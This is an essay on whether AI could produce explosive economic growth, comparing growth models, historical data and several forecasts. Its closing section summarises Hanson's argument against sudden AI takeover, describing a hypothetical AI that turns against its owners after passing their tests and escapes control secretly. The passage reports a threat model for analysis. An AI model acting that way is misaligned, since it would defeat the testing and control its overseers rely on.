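Better data now exist for a small part of the world. In *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline*, Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) assembled annual figures for output per person in six European countries. They confirm that sustained growth is recent but reject the idea that living standards never rose in the long run before industrialization. In *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry and Zhai (2025) treat growth in north-west Europe after 1700 as the continuation of a process that began in the fourteenth century. This favours a slow build-up over a sudden break, at least in that region. It fits less well with Kremer's explanation, in which growing populations speed up progress, because the Black Death cut Europe's population in the fourteenth century.

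### A fifteenfold rise from almost nothing

Comparisons between AI and the Industrial Revolution usually rely on the factor by which growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, "similarly to how the Industrial Revolution accelerated global growth."

The economist Matt Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, accepts that growth rose by a large multiple. British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly fifteen times as fast. He objects that 0.07% is so close to zero that ten times as much is still very little. Single years of 0.7% growth were relatively common at the outset of the Industrial Revolution, while years with ten times the average growth are much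 rarer now.

Other data on the British economy support his view. In *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance*, Broadberry and Wallis (2017) find that output per person rose in half of the years between 1700 and 1750, by an average of 4.76%, and fell in the other half, by an average of 4.31%. Average growth in the good years was therefore nearly seventy times Clancy's medieval average, but the declines in the bad years cancelled nearly all of it.

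A ratio with a tiny denominator also varies greatly with the choice of dates and data. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, compares longer periods and finds a much smaller increase than Clancy, while Halperin's rounded figures imply a much larger one. The last column below applies each multiple to today's per-person growth rate of 2%.

| Source | Growth per person before | Growth per person after | Multiple | Applied to 2% |
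|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadberry | 0.13% (1086–1700) | 0.48% (1700–1870) | 3.7 | 7% |
| Clancy | 0.07% (1252–1652) | 1.02% (1850–1913) | 15 | 30% |
| Halperin | 0.01% (before about 1750) | 1% (from about 1870) | 100 | 200% |

All of these forecasts claim the same precedent, so the precedent does not favour a tenfold increase over a fourfold or a hundredfold one.

### Measuring the jump in standard deviations

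Clancy replaces the ratio with a comparison to the ordinary ups and downs of the economy. The standard deviation of growth is, roughly, how far a typical year's growth lies from the average. His method has four steps:

1. Find how much average growth rose. From 0.07% to 1.02% is 0.95 percentage points.
2. Find the standard deviation of yearly growth in the economy that sped up.
3. Divide the rise by that standard deviation, to express the size of the acceleration in standard deviations.
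4. Multiply the result by the standard deviation of yearly growth in leading economies today, and add this to their current average growth.

To illustrate with round numbers, if the old standard deviation was 5 percentage points, the rise of 0.95 points was 0.19 standard deviations. If the modern standard deviation is 4 points, a rise of 0.19 standard deviations today would be about 0.8 points, which would take growth from 2% to 2.8%. Clancy also gets about 2.8% a year using his own data. That would be noticeably faster than today's growth, but only about a tenth of the rate that advocates of explosive growth have in mind.

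It is reasonable to judge how surprising a growth rate would be by how much growth already varies from year to year. By that measure, Clancy's figures imply that a year of 1% growth would not have surprised anyone in 1750. This weakens a common reply to people who find 20% growth unbelievable, which is that people in the 1700s would have found the growth to come just as unbelievable.

Decades of such years would have been astonishing, though. At 0.07% a year, incomes rose by about a third in the four centuries to 1652. At 1.02% a year, they nearly doubled in the 63 years to 1913. Measuring the change against year-to-year swings makes it look small because what was new was that growth persisted. This does not answer the objection to the tenfold forecast, since long-run average growth rates in the leading economies have also been very stable, and sustained growth of 20% would be at least as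 great a break with them.

More fundamentally, volatility has no clear connection with what a new technology can do. If the modern standard deviation in the example were 2 points instead of 4, the predicted growth rate would fall from 2.8% to 2.4%. So if a government became better at preventing recessions, the forecast for AI would fall even though nothing about AI had changed.

Income per person also fell in some years of the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry and Wallis divide long-run growth into the contributions of years when income per person grew and years when it shrank. They calculate each contribution by multiplying the share of such years by the average change in income during them.

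| British output per person | 1700–1750 | 1800–1870 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years with growth | 50% | 61% |
| Average change in growing years | +4.76% | +3.00% |
| Average change in shrinking years | −4.31% | −2.73% |
| Contribution of growing years | +2.38 points | +1.85 points |
| Contribution of shrinking years | −2.15 points | −1.05 points |
| Average growth over all years | 0.23% | 0.79% |

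Average growth more than tripled, even though growth in good years slowed. The whole increase came from bad years becoming rarer and milder. Broadberry and Wallis find the same pattern in their other long series and in 18 rich countries after 1950, where the share of years in which the economy shrank fell from about a third to an eighth.

This supports Clancy's scepticism better than the standard deviations do. If British output had stood still in the years it shrank between 1700 and 1750, average growth would have been 2.38% instead of 0.23%, a tenfold acceleration without faster growth in any year when output rose. This is an upper limit, because some of the best years were recoveries from bad ones, but it shows how much an unstable economy could gain by avoiding losses. A rich economy today has little left to gain this way. If output falls by 2% in one year out of eight, preventing every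 fall adds only a quarter of a percentage point to average growth. A tenfold acceleration now would have to come from much faster growth in good years, and the British record contains no example of that.

These findings are about output per person, but much of the case for explosive growth is about total output. Clancy's method cannot easily test that case for the whole world because it needs yearly figures from before industrialization, which exist for only a few countries.

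### Electricity, computers and steady 2% growth

Charles Jones raises a different objection in a summer 2026 article, discussed on the economics blog Conversable Economist. He argues that if a major technology can multiply the growth rate, electricity and later technologies should have permanently raised American growth above 2% a year, but they did not.

Computing is the most striking case. According to Jones, the computers on an ordinary desk now have about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Anyone who had known this in advance might have expected an economic explosion, which did not occur. Jones also notes that many earlier inventions automated part of research, for example by providing better instruments, so AI would not be the first technology to help produce new ideas.

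New technologies have raised growth for a few years at a time without moving the long-run average. The spread of broadband, for example, added about one percentage point to growth in the United States in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Life can also change completely without extreme growth. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) responds to a forecast that AI would raise American growth above 20% within ten years. It says the fifty years after 1870 created an "entirely different world" of electricity, consumer goods and rapid travel, but its author knew of no extreme growth figures from those years.

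One reply, suggested by Conversable Economist, is that all of the inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%, so steady growth does not show that they had no effect. Suppose a major invention adds a percentage point to growth for thirty years, while firms work out how to use it, and then adds nothing more. If another invention arrives just as the first runs out, growth stays at 2%, but without the second it would have fallen to 1%. A graph of actual growth cannot show what would have happened without electricity.

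The reply is plausible, but it gives only limited support to the case for explosive growth, because AI could matter as much as electricity did and still leave growth at 2%. To raise the rate, AI would have to add more than earlier inventions did, or add it before their effects fade. The reply also requires inventions to have arrived at just the right pace for 150 years, which seems a remarkable coincidence. Jones's own theory avoids this coincidence by attributing steady growth to the growing supply of researchers. If that theory is right, past inventions left the growth rate unchanged because none of them could replace researchers.

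A graph that begins in 1870 also leaves out most of the acceleration that the argument is about. By Halperin's figures, growth rose from 0.1% a year around 1750 to 1% around 1870, and then to 2%. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that growth has risen greatly over history and nobody fully understands why, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase. That seems right, but it shows only that another increase is possible. The steady record is still good evidence about the kinds of inventions people have made since 1870, and it should lower the probability that AI will break the pattern unless there is a specific reason to think AI is different.

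### Few cases, disputed causes and slow spread

Scholars can study only two accelerations within the human economy in any detail, farming and industry. Hanson counts a third, the appearance of humans, but the evidence for it is fossil brain sizes. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which features an acceleration must have and which were accidents.

Scholars disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, even though it is the best-documented change in growth mode. Smith (2026), in *Labor shortages and industrial advancement*, describes a prominent account by the economic historian Robert Allen, in which British workers were expensive and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that replaced workers. Garfinkel summarizes a longer chain of events, in which expanding trade created a boom in English textiles, the boom raised wages, and work in trade and manufacturing spread literacy.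 These conditions made it worthwhile to develop steam power and eventually organized research, after which growth could sustain itself. Smith reports new evidence that wartime labour shortages pushed English farmers to adopt labour-saving technology, which fits part of this story.

Population size alone does not explain why industrialization began in Britain, since China had roughly thirty times as many people. Some scholars explain it by culture. *Culture and the Great Escape* distinguishes the ideas of elites from everyday habits such as individualism, marriage patterns and the work ethic. Claims about elite ideas tend to rest on introspection and anecdote, while everyday habits are easier to measure.

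The Industrial Revolution cannot by itself support a forecast about AI until we know what caused it, because each explanation leads to a different forecast. If high wages drove invention, firms today have a similar reason to automate, and the pattern could repeat. If growth took off because people stopped depending on plants for energy, that change could happen only once. If growth took off because more people produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people, machines that do research could restart that feedback loop. If culture was decisive, it is unclear what AI would have to change.

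Industrialization was also slow. Broadberry calls Britain's growth of 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870 "still not particularly fast". Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, finds that productivity growth rose only gradually, to between 0.6 and 0.8% a year in 1830–60, and that the age of steam came after 1830. James Watt had patented his improved engine more than 60 years earlier, in 1769. People living through industrialization would not have seen a sudden jump in the growth rate, and the full size of the increase became visible only after several generations.

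Sustained growth took longer still to reach the rest of the world, and some countries have never had much of it. The most developed economies had 2.4 times the output per person of the poorest in 1870 and 4.2 times in 1960, according to a Lumen Learning textbook. In *The Industrial Revolution*, published by the Minneapolis Fed, the economist Robert Lucas puts American output per person at about 15 times that of the poorest economies of Africa and South Asia. Someone who expects AI to follow the precedent closely should therefore expect decades of uneven change and no worldwide boom.

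But slow spread in the past does not guarantee slow spread now. In his exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. Even if the rest of the economy does not change, the automated part adds about five percentage points to total growth when it makes up a tenth of the economy, and ten a year or two later. The example assumes that the automated part can keep doubling without scarce inputs from elsewhere, which British industry could not do.

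### How large and how soon

Even if these objections are correct, a long period of steady growth does not prove that the rate is fixed. Growth in output per person was close to zero for centuries and is now about 2% a year in the leading economies. Anyone who rejects explosive growth only because it is unprecedented has to explain why the same reasoning would have failed in 1700. None of the critics discussed here denies that growth could accelerate again.

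The same British history points to growth of 2.8% or 30% a year after another acceleration, depending on the yardstick. Adding the original 0.95 percentage points to today's 2% gives almost 3%. A forecast therefore has to draw on something besides the precedent. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, reason from the economic forces that produce growth. They expect AI's abilities to keep exploding, but consider 4–5% a year a sensible baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, which is well above Clancy's figure and far below a tenfold increase.

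The date of the next acceleration is also hard to estimate from history, because two past accelerations are too few to show whether their timing depends on calendar time or on how often the economy has doubled. A participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay noticed that the two sides were implicitly making different assumptions about this. If accelerations happen at random over calendar time, two in about 10,000 years means an average of one every 5,000 years, and the chance of another in the next century is about 2%. If they depend on doublings, the estimate changes. In Hanson's figures, world product doubled about nine times under hunting and about eight times under farming. At 3% growth, it would double a little over four times in the next century, so a rate of one acceleration for every eight doublings gives a chance of about 40%.

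The Industrial Revolution may be more useful as an example of how growth escapes a limit. *Explosive growth from substitution* focuses on the economy's shift away from dependence on land, and AI might end a similar dependence on human labour. If AI performed every task without workers, output per person could become arbitrarily large. But labour has far more varied uses than farmland had, and workers' share of income had not fallen much when the essay appeared in the 2020s. The growth record before 1900 cannot show whether AI can replace labour as thoroughly as industry replaced land, because that depends on tasks, costs and bottlenecks.

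## How AI could speed up growth, and what could hold it back

Economists who ask what AI could do to growth usually begin with a production function, a formula that turns an economy's inputs into its output. A common one is

Y = A · K^0.4 · L^0.6

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponents roughly match the shares of American income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Because they add up to 1, doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 32%, because the same number of workers has to run twice as many machines.

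Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it stops an economy from growing for ever through saving alone. Each doubling of the machines costs twice as much as the last and raises output by the same 32%, while wear and tear rises in proportion to the number of machines. Eventually all investment goes on replacing worn-out machines. Growth in output per person then has to come from better technology.

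### Workers that firms can build

If machines could do everything workers do, firms could add labour by building more machines. Capital would take labour's place in the formula, which would simplify to Y = A · K. Doubling the number of machines would then double output, however many there already were. Firms could reinvest output in more machines, which would produce more output, and the economy could grow at a steady rate without new ideas.

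The speed of growth depends mainly on what a digital worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy that invests part of its output in both ordinary capital and digital workers, with technology held fixed. In this model, growth exceeds 30% a year if one digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7) in hardware and electricity, where s is the share of output that people save. With a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost, also $15,000, combines the price of AI hardware with a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second.

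The result is therefore right at the threshold, and a different guess about the brain would change it a lot. In this model, growth is proportional to the cost of a digital worker raised to the power −0.7. If digital workers cost ten times as much, growth would be 6% instead of 30%, and wear and tear could offset most of that. Cheaper hardware or more efficient software would raise growth.

The general point does not depend on these numbers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares several families of growth model and finds that automating production enough for machines to replicate themselves would by itself change growth dramatically.

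### Research that pays for more research

Machines that replicate themselves give fast but steady growth. For growth to accelerate, the machines must also produce ideas. This restores the feedback loop in Kremer's and Roodman's models, with AI researchers in place of extra people.

Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the loop might fizzle. The usual measure of this difficulty comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In Erdil and Besiroglu's reading of it, a lasting 10% increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 3.2%. Whether the loop gains or loses strength can be worked out by following one round of it:

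1. The economy adds 10% to its machines, including the ones that do research.
2. The extra machines in production raise output by 10% × β, where β is the exponent on everything in production that firms can build.
3. The extra research eventually raises technology, and with it output, by another 3.2%.
4. If the two gains together exceed 10%, output has grown by more than the inputs did. The next round of investment is then proportionally larger than the last, and growth speeds up.

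Growth therefore accelerates when β + 0.32 > 1, or β > 0.68. If machines did all the work, β should be about 1, because a second copy of every factory and its machine staff would produce as much as the first. That would make the sum about 1.32. Even if a scarce input such as land lowered β to 0.7, growth would still accelerate.

In today's economy β, the exponent on capital, is about 0.4. Adding 0.32 gives 0.72, which is an overestimate because most researchers are people, whom firms cannot build. The sum falls at least 0.28 short of 1, which explains why modern growth is steady. If AI did all research and a fraction x of other work, the condition for growth to accelerate would become 0.4 + 0.6x + 0.32 > 1, so x would have to exceed about 47%.

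Growth theorists call growth "explosive" when it meets this condition, because nothing in the equations limits the growth rate. This definition differs from Davidson's threshold of 30% a year. An economy could meet the condition and still take decades to reach 30%, while an economy of self-replicating machines could grow at a steady 35% without meeting it.

### Two centuries of automation and steady growth

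Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, and growth has not exploded. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of this process, so its model has to explain the steady growth of the past as well as a possible acceleration.

In a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, the exponent on capital, α, is the share of tasks that machines do. Long-run growth in output per person is then g / (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology. If technology improves by 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.7% a year when machines do 40% of tasks, 5% when they do 80%, and 20% when they do 95%. Under this model, growth and capital's share of income should both have risen for two hundred years, but neither did for most of the twentieth century.

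Aghion and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a 1967 observation by William Baumol. When an industry becomes very productive, its products get cheap, and people spend a smaller part of their income on them. Farming is the standard example. Doubling farm productivity again would barely affect total output in rich countries, because food is such a small part of what they produce. Spending shifts to goods and services that are still slow and expensive to produce, and growth depends increasingly on them.

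With this effect in the model, growth can stay steady and capital's share of income can stay well below 100% even when machines do nearly everything. It can also prevent explosive growth when AI automates research, if some essential step in research stays slow. Whether automation makes growth explode or continue as before therefore depends on how much the slow tasks hold back the fast ones.

### How little automation might be enough

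In the most optimistic case, slow tasks barely hold the others back. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another. Better AI software speeds up research on chips, better chips let more AI researchers run, and both raise output in the rest of the economy. The paper calls this the technological feedback loop. In its economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research and computers.

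Whether growth in the combined system becomes explosive depends on workers' share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs. Using past data, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that growth would become explosive if AI took over 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate.

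The threshold is so much lower than the 47% above mainly because returns to research have diminished far more slowly in computer hardware than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research therefore does about ten times as much to bring on a growth explosion as automating one in ordinary production. In the model's most dramatic simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

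These results assume that AI can always make up for slow human tasks by doing more of the others, because the model combines tasks in the same way as the formula at the start of this section. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks, which they believe matter. In an economy with bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less than the last, though Davidson and colleagues also show that AI could offset this by taking over new tasks fast enough. An economy just past the threshold might still need many decades to get anywhere near infinity.

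Doubts about the research loop itself have also grown. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, modellers usually infer that AI researchers improving AI would accelerate progress without limit if the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research effort behind it. But that past effort was spread over many years. A million AI researchers who start on the same day have to work in parallel, and some experiments cannot begin until others have finished.

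Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the important quantity is the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. If every new AI system takes six months to build, there are only twenty generations in ten years, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations get shorter fast enough. For example, if the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. But training runs and chip factories take time, so generations can only get so short.

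Ord also finds a kind of growth that the standard equations leave out, in which the growth rate doubles at fixed intervals. This is faster than any exponential, but output never becomes infinite at a particular date. His argument against infinite growth therefore still allows very fast progress. He is also modelling the capability of AI, and the economy could grow slowly even if AI were very capable.

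Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each part of the loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the most likely because building more chips needs no new ideas, but it is also the slowest and depends most on factories.

### Why free software would barely raise output

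Suppose the economy consists of two equally important groups of tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. This means that neither group can easily replace the other, much as a restaurant cannot make up for a missing cook by hiring more waiters. If the groups produce amounts a and b, total output with this elasticity is

Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Both groups start at 1, so Y is 1. Suppose AI then makes the first group steadily cheaper and more plentiful while the second stays the same.

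| Output of the automated group | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| unlimited | 2 |

Making half of the economy's tasks free only doubles output, and most of that gain arrives by the time the automated tasks are ten times as plentiful. The tasks that AI has not improved are weak links that limit total output. In an example from Charles Jones that Conversable Economist relays, one faulty seal caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and improving every other part would not have saved it.

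The example leaves out what happens to the workers. If everyone who used to do the free tasks moved to the remaining ones, the second group's output would double too, and total output would be 4 instead of 2. That would take time and retraining, and it would only work if a programmer, for example, could become an electrician.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the general formula. If tasks that account for a share S of spending become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1 / (1 − S))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The table applies the formula to two of the paper's examples, software and cognitive work, and to two larger shares.

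| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Across each row, the results depend heavily on σ, especially when AI does nearly everything. If σ is 1 or above, making a single task free would send output to infinity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, others prefer 0.5, and published estimates run from below 1 to above 1. The estimates come from ordinary changes in prices and wages, so they may not apply to a world in which most work costs nothing.

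### Jones's slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate how fast weak links would disappear from how fast they disappeared in the past. They find that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in American private businesses' productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. More of the gain came from machines improving at a task after they took it over than from the initial replacement of people, because machines improve faster than people do.

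They then let automation continue in a model where it also speeds up research. Their cautious version assumes that machines keep improving as they have across American business. Growth rises from 2% to about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and if AI can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

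Even in the fast version, growth takes more than thirty years to explode, because the last weak-link tasks must be automated first. If people always have to do a few percent of tasks, growth never explodes. It rises for a time and then falls below today's rate, to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

The draft is preliminary, and its historical part depends on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked a chatbot's research tool which tasks had become automated in each year. When they halve the rate of automation the tool reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The fast version also starts at 4.2% growth, roughly twice the actual rate, so it is more useful as an illustration of what an explosion might look like than as a forecast.

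Jones is open to a large acceleration. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects large gains only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. He adds that the dangers may come sooner. He told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's programme, that the lack of good robots is an obvious bottleneck, and that AI could help design them over perhaps a decade of trial and error. Machines could then do everything people can, and his models would predict explosive growth. He therefore disagrees with those who expect explosive growth mainly about timing.

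### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to the next few years. The Anthropic Institute published it that September, and Anthropic sells AI, so it has a financial interest in how large people expect the effects to be. But the paper's three scenarios range from almost no change to an upheaval, and it gives no probabilities for them.

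Each scenario starts from the same estimate for mid-2026. AI can significantly help with about 14% of the work people do, measured by pay, and people use it for about a tenth of that work, or roughly 1.4% of all work. The scenarios differ in how quickly the 1.4% share rises.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it there | 20% | 40% | 60% |
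| Share of all work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the substantial scenario, AI is involved in 12% of work and cuts the cost of that work by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Labour accounts for 60% of costs, so productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3%. GDP rises by more than that because it makes sense to build more machines when machines can do more of the work. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI.

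Growth of 15.4% would be far above anything the United States has seen since the Second World War. The best year of the dot-com boom was 1999, when growth was 4.7%. Reaching 15.4% would require the share of work involving AI to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues also asked nearly 11,000 American adults what they expect AI to do by 2030 and put the median answers into the model. The result was close to the substantial scenario.

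Faster research contributes almost nothing in any of the three scenarios. Research spending in the model is a roughly fixed part of GDP, so an economy that is 5% larger does 5% more research, and technology improves by 1.05% a year instead of 1%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. The paper treats this as a lower bound because the model leaves out important ways AI could speed up its own development. The model can include those gains only through the improvement it assumes in what AI can do.

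In the extreme scenario, AI does 27% of all work by itself in 2030. That is more than twice the 13% threshold of Davidson and colleagues, yet growth is 15% and does not explode. Korinek is an author of both models. Their results differ because Davidson and colleagues' model has strong feedback from research and no bottlenecks, while the other has bottlenecks and hardly any feedback. Nobody has yet measured the feedback or the bottlenecks well enough to say which model is closer to the truth.

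### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, and show how easily it does so. Their objection is to what the model takes for granted. (Imas also works for a company that sells AI. On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind.) Moll and Imas list five things that all have to be true for growth to reach double digits soon:

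1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second condition is Baumol's point again. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people may get far more of it yet spend less on it, so its share of GDP would shrink. The money would go instead to things AI cannot supply, such as land, a nurse's company or a messy repair job. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because it can fail even if the technology works perfectly.

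The fifth condition does not seem to be necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's digital workers produce 30% growth with no technological progress, and in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario growth passes 15% while research adds almost nothing. AI probably wouldn't improve that fast, though, unless it were already helping to develop itself. In that case, the first and fifth conditions tend to hold or fail together, and treating all five as separate makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. Five independent conditions with a 70% chance each would all hold only 17% of the time. If they depend on one another, the chance could be much higher.

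Moll and Imas also recommend guessing how much richer people will be in fifteen years before guessing a growth rate. For people to become twice as rich in that time, growth must be 4.7% a year, which is why they think their baseline of 4–5% is already a very large effect. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. This is a useful check on careless predictions of double-digit growth, though it cannot show that a tenfold rise is impossible.

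Moll has bet money on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose $240,000 if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises by at least 15% within a year before the end of 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen lose $60,000 if it does not. The increase is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count, and the population figure includes only humans.

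At odds of 4 to 1, the bet is worth taking for someone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%. It tests only part of the disagreement, because Moll would still win if growth reached 12%, far above his baseline, or if the explosion came in 2036.

### What believers in faster growth can answer

The simplest reply to Jones is that automation will arrive earlier than he allows. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by the blogger Bayesian Investor, accepts much of his framework but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones was presenting by that summer. It argues that weak links are real but that AI will remove them within years, because AI can also design robots and reorganize factories.

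Another reply is that a one-off gain can produce explosive growth while it lasts. If AI made 95% of tasks free and the elasticity were 0.5, output would eventually be 20 times as large. That would add about 6% a year to growth if spread over fifty years, or 35% if spread over ten. Even with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the gain over ten years would be nearly 14% a year. Weak links limit how far output can rise, but how fast it rises depends on how quickly AI takes over the other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu count this kind of rapid catch-up as a separate route to explosive growth and accept that it might be temporary.

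Besiroglu also points to precedents in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk. Poor countries catching up with rich ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. This shows that double-digit growth is physically possible, since people built factories, roads and power stations at that pace. But those countries were copying existing technologies and selling much of what they made to richer customers, while the world as a whole has nobody to copy from.

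Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and scarce land or energy, and criticize most of them for lacking numbers. Anyone who argues that energy will limit growth should be able to say how large the economy could get before the limit matters. A limit at a hundred times today's output would still allow about 17 years of growth at 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* treats this sort of study as a useful thought experiment with a limited method. That seems right, because the models are much more informative about what would follow if AI could replace workers in nearly everything than about whether it will.

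Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, and the models above support this. Both camps agree that growth explodes if machines can do every task, but not if people still do some large and essential part of the work. They disagree about how many tasks will resist automation, for how long, and how much the rest of the economy depends on them.

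### A growth mode or a good few decades

Each of Hanson's growth modes lasted through several doublings of the economy, so a burst of growth that ends when AI runs out of tasks to take over would not count as a new mode, even if it made everyone much richer.

| What AI takes over | Growth during the change | Growth afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of office work | 2–5%, or 15% if very fast | Back towards 2% | A good few years or decades |
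| Nearly everything, but some tasks stay human | Could pass 10% for a decade or more | About 0.5% | A good few decades |
| All production, with little new technology | A high, steady rate | The same | A new growth mode |
| All production and all research | Rises continually | Unknown, since some limit must intervene | Continuous acceleration |

The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario belongs in the first row. In its model, AI can do only cognitive work, which employs 62% of American workers, so the surge would have to fade once AI had spread through that work. To keep growing at 15%, the economy would need robots that could take over physical work too. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% growth also belongs there if it lasts only while firms learn to use AI. It would still double incomes in about 15 years, instead of the usual 35.

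Self-replicating machines that keep the economy growing at 30% a year would be a new mode in Hanson's sense, but a much slower one than he predicted. They would multiply the growth rate by about ten, while each of the past transitions he describes multiplied it by well over a hundred. Growth could follow Roodman's accelerating curve only in the last row, where machines also do the research.

Early in a boom, we could not tell whether growth would eventually explode or slow down. In Jones and Tonetti's cautious simulation, the economy that eventually explodes and the one that eventually slows to 0.5% growth grow at practically the same rate for 75 years. They diverge only when machines reach the last few tasks, which they take over in the first economy but not in the second.

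## The argument that past transitions point to low risk

Robin Hanson expects the next growth mode to be far faster than most economists would believe, but he thinks a sudden AI takeover is very unlikely. He bases both views largely on the same history. He argued the point at length in 2008 against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He restated his position in *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023), after ChatGPT alarmed many people.

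His argument has five steps:

1. If past trends continue, the world economy will enter another growth transition within the next few centuries, and AI is its most likely cause.
2. In earlier transitions, large parts of the world sped up together. No tiny part suddenly destroyed the rest.
3. The next transition should last about a decade.
4. A decade gives companies enough time to discover dangerous AI behaviour through the testing they already do on large computer systems.
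5. A sudden takeover by one AI system is therefore unlikely.

The scenario Hanson rejects is called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition, in which an AI becomes far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours. Hanson argues that this would require one small AI project to find an innovation that made it more powerful than the rest of the world combined. It would have to stop competitors from using the innovation, coordinate its own enormous operations, and pursue its own goals instead of serving as a tool. It would also have to turn against its owners after passing their tests, too quickly or too secretly for anyone to stop it.

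In 2008 Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

### Whether growth trends apply to AI

Hanson treats the arrivals of farming and industry as earlier examples of the coming transition, and in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum) he calls them "singularities" too. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, which means finding similar past cases and assuming the new one will turn out much like them.

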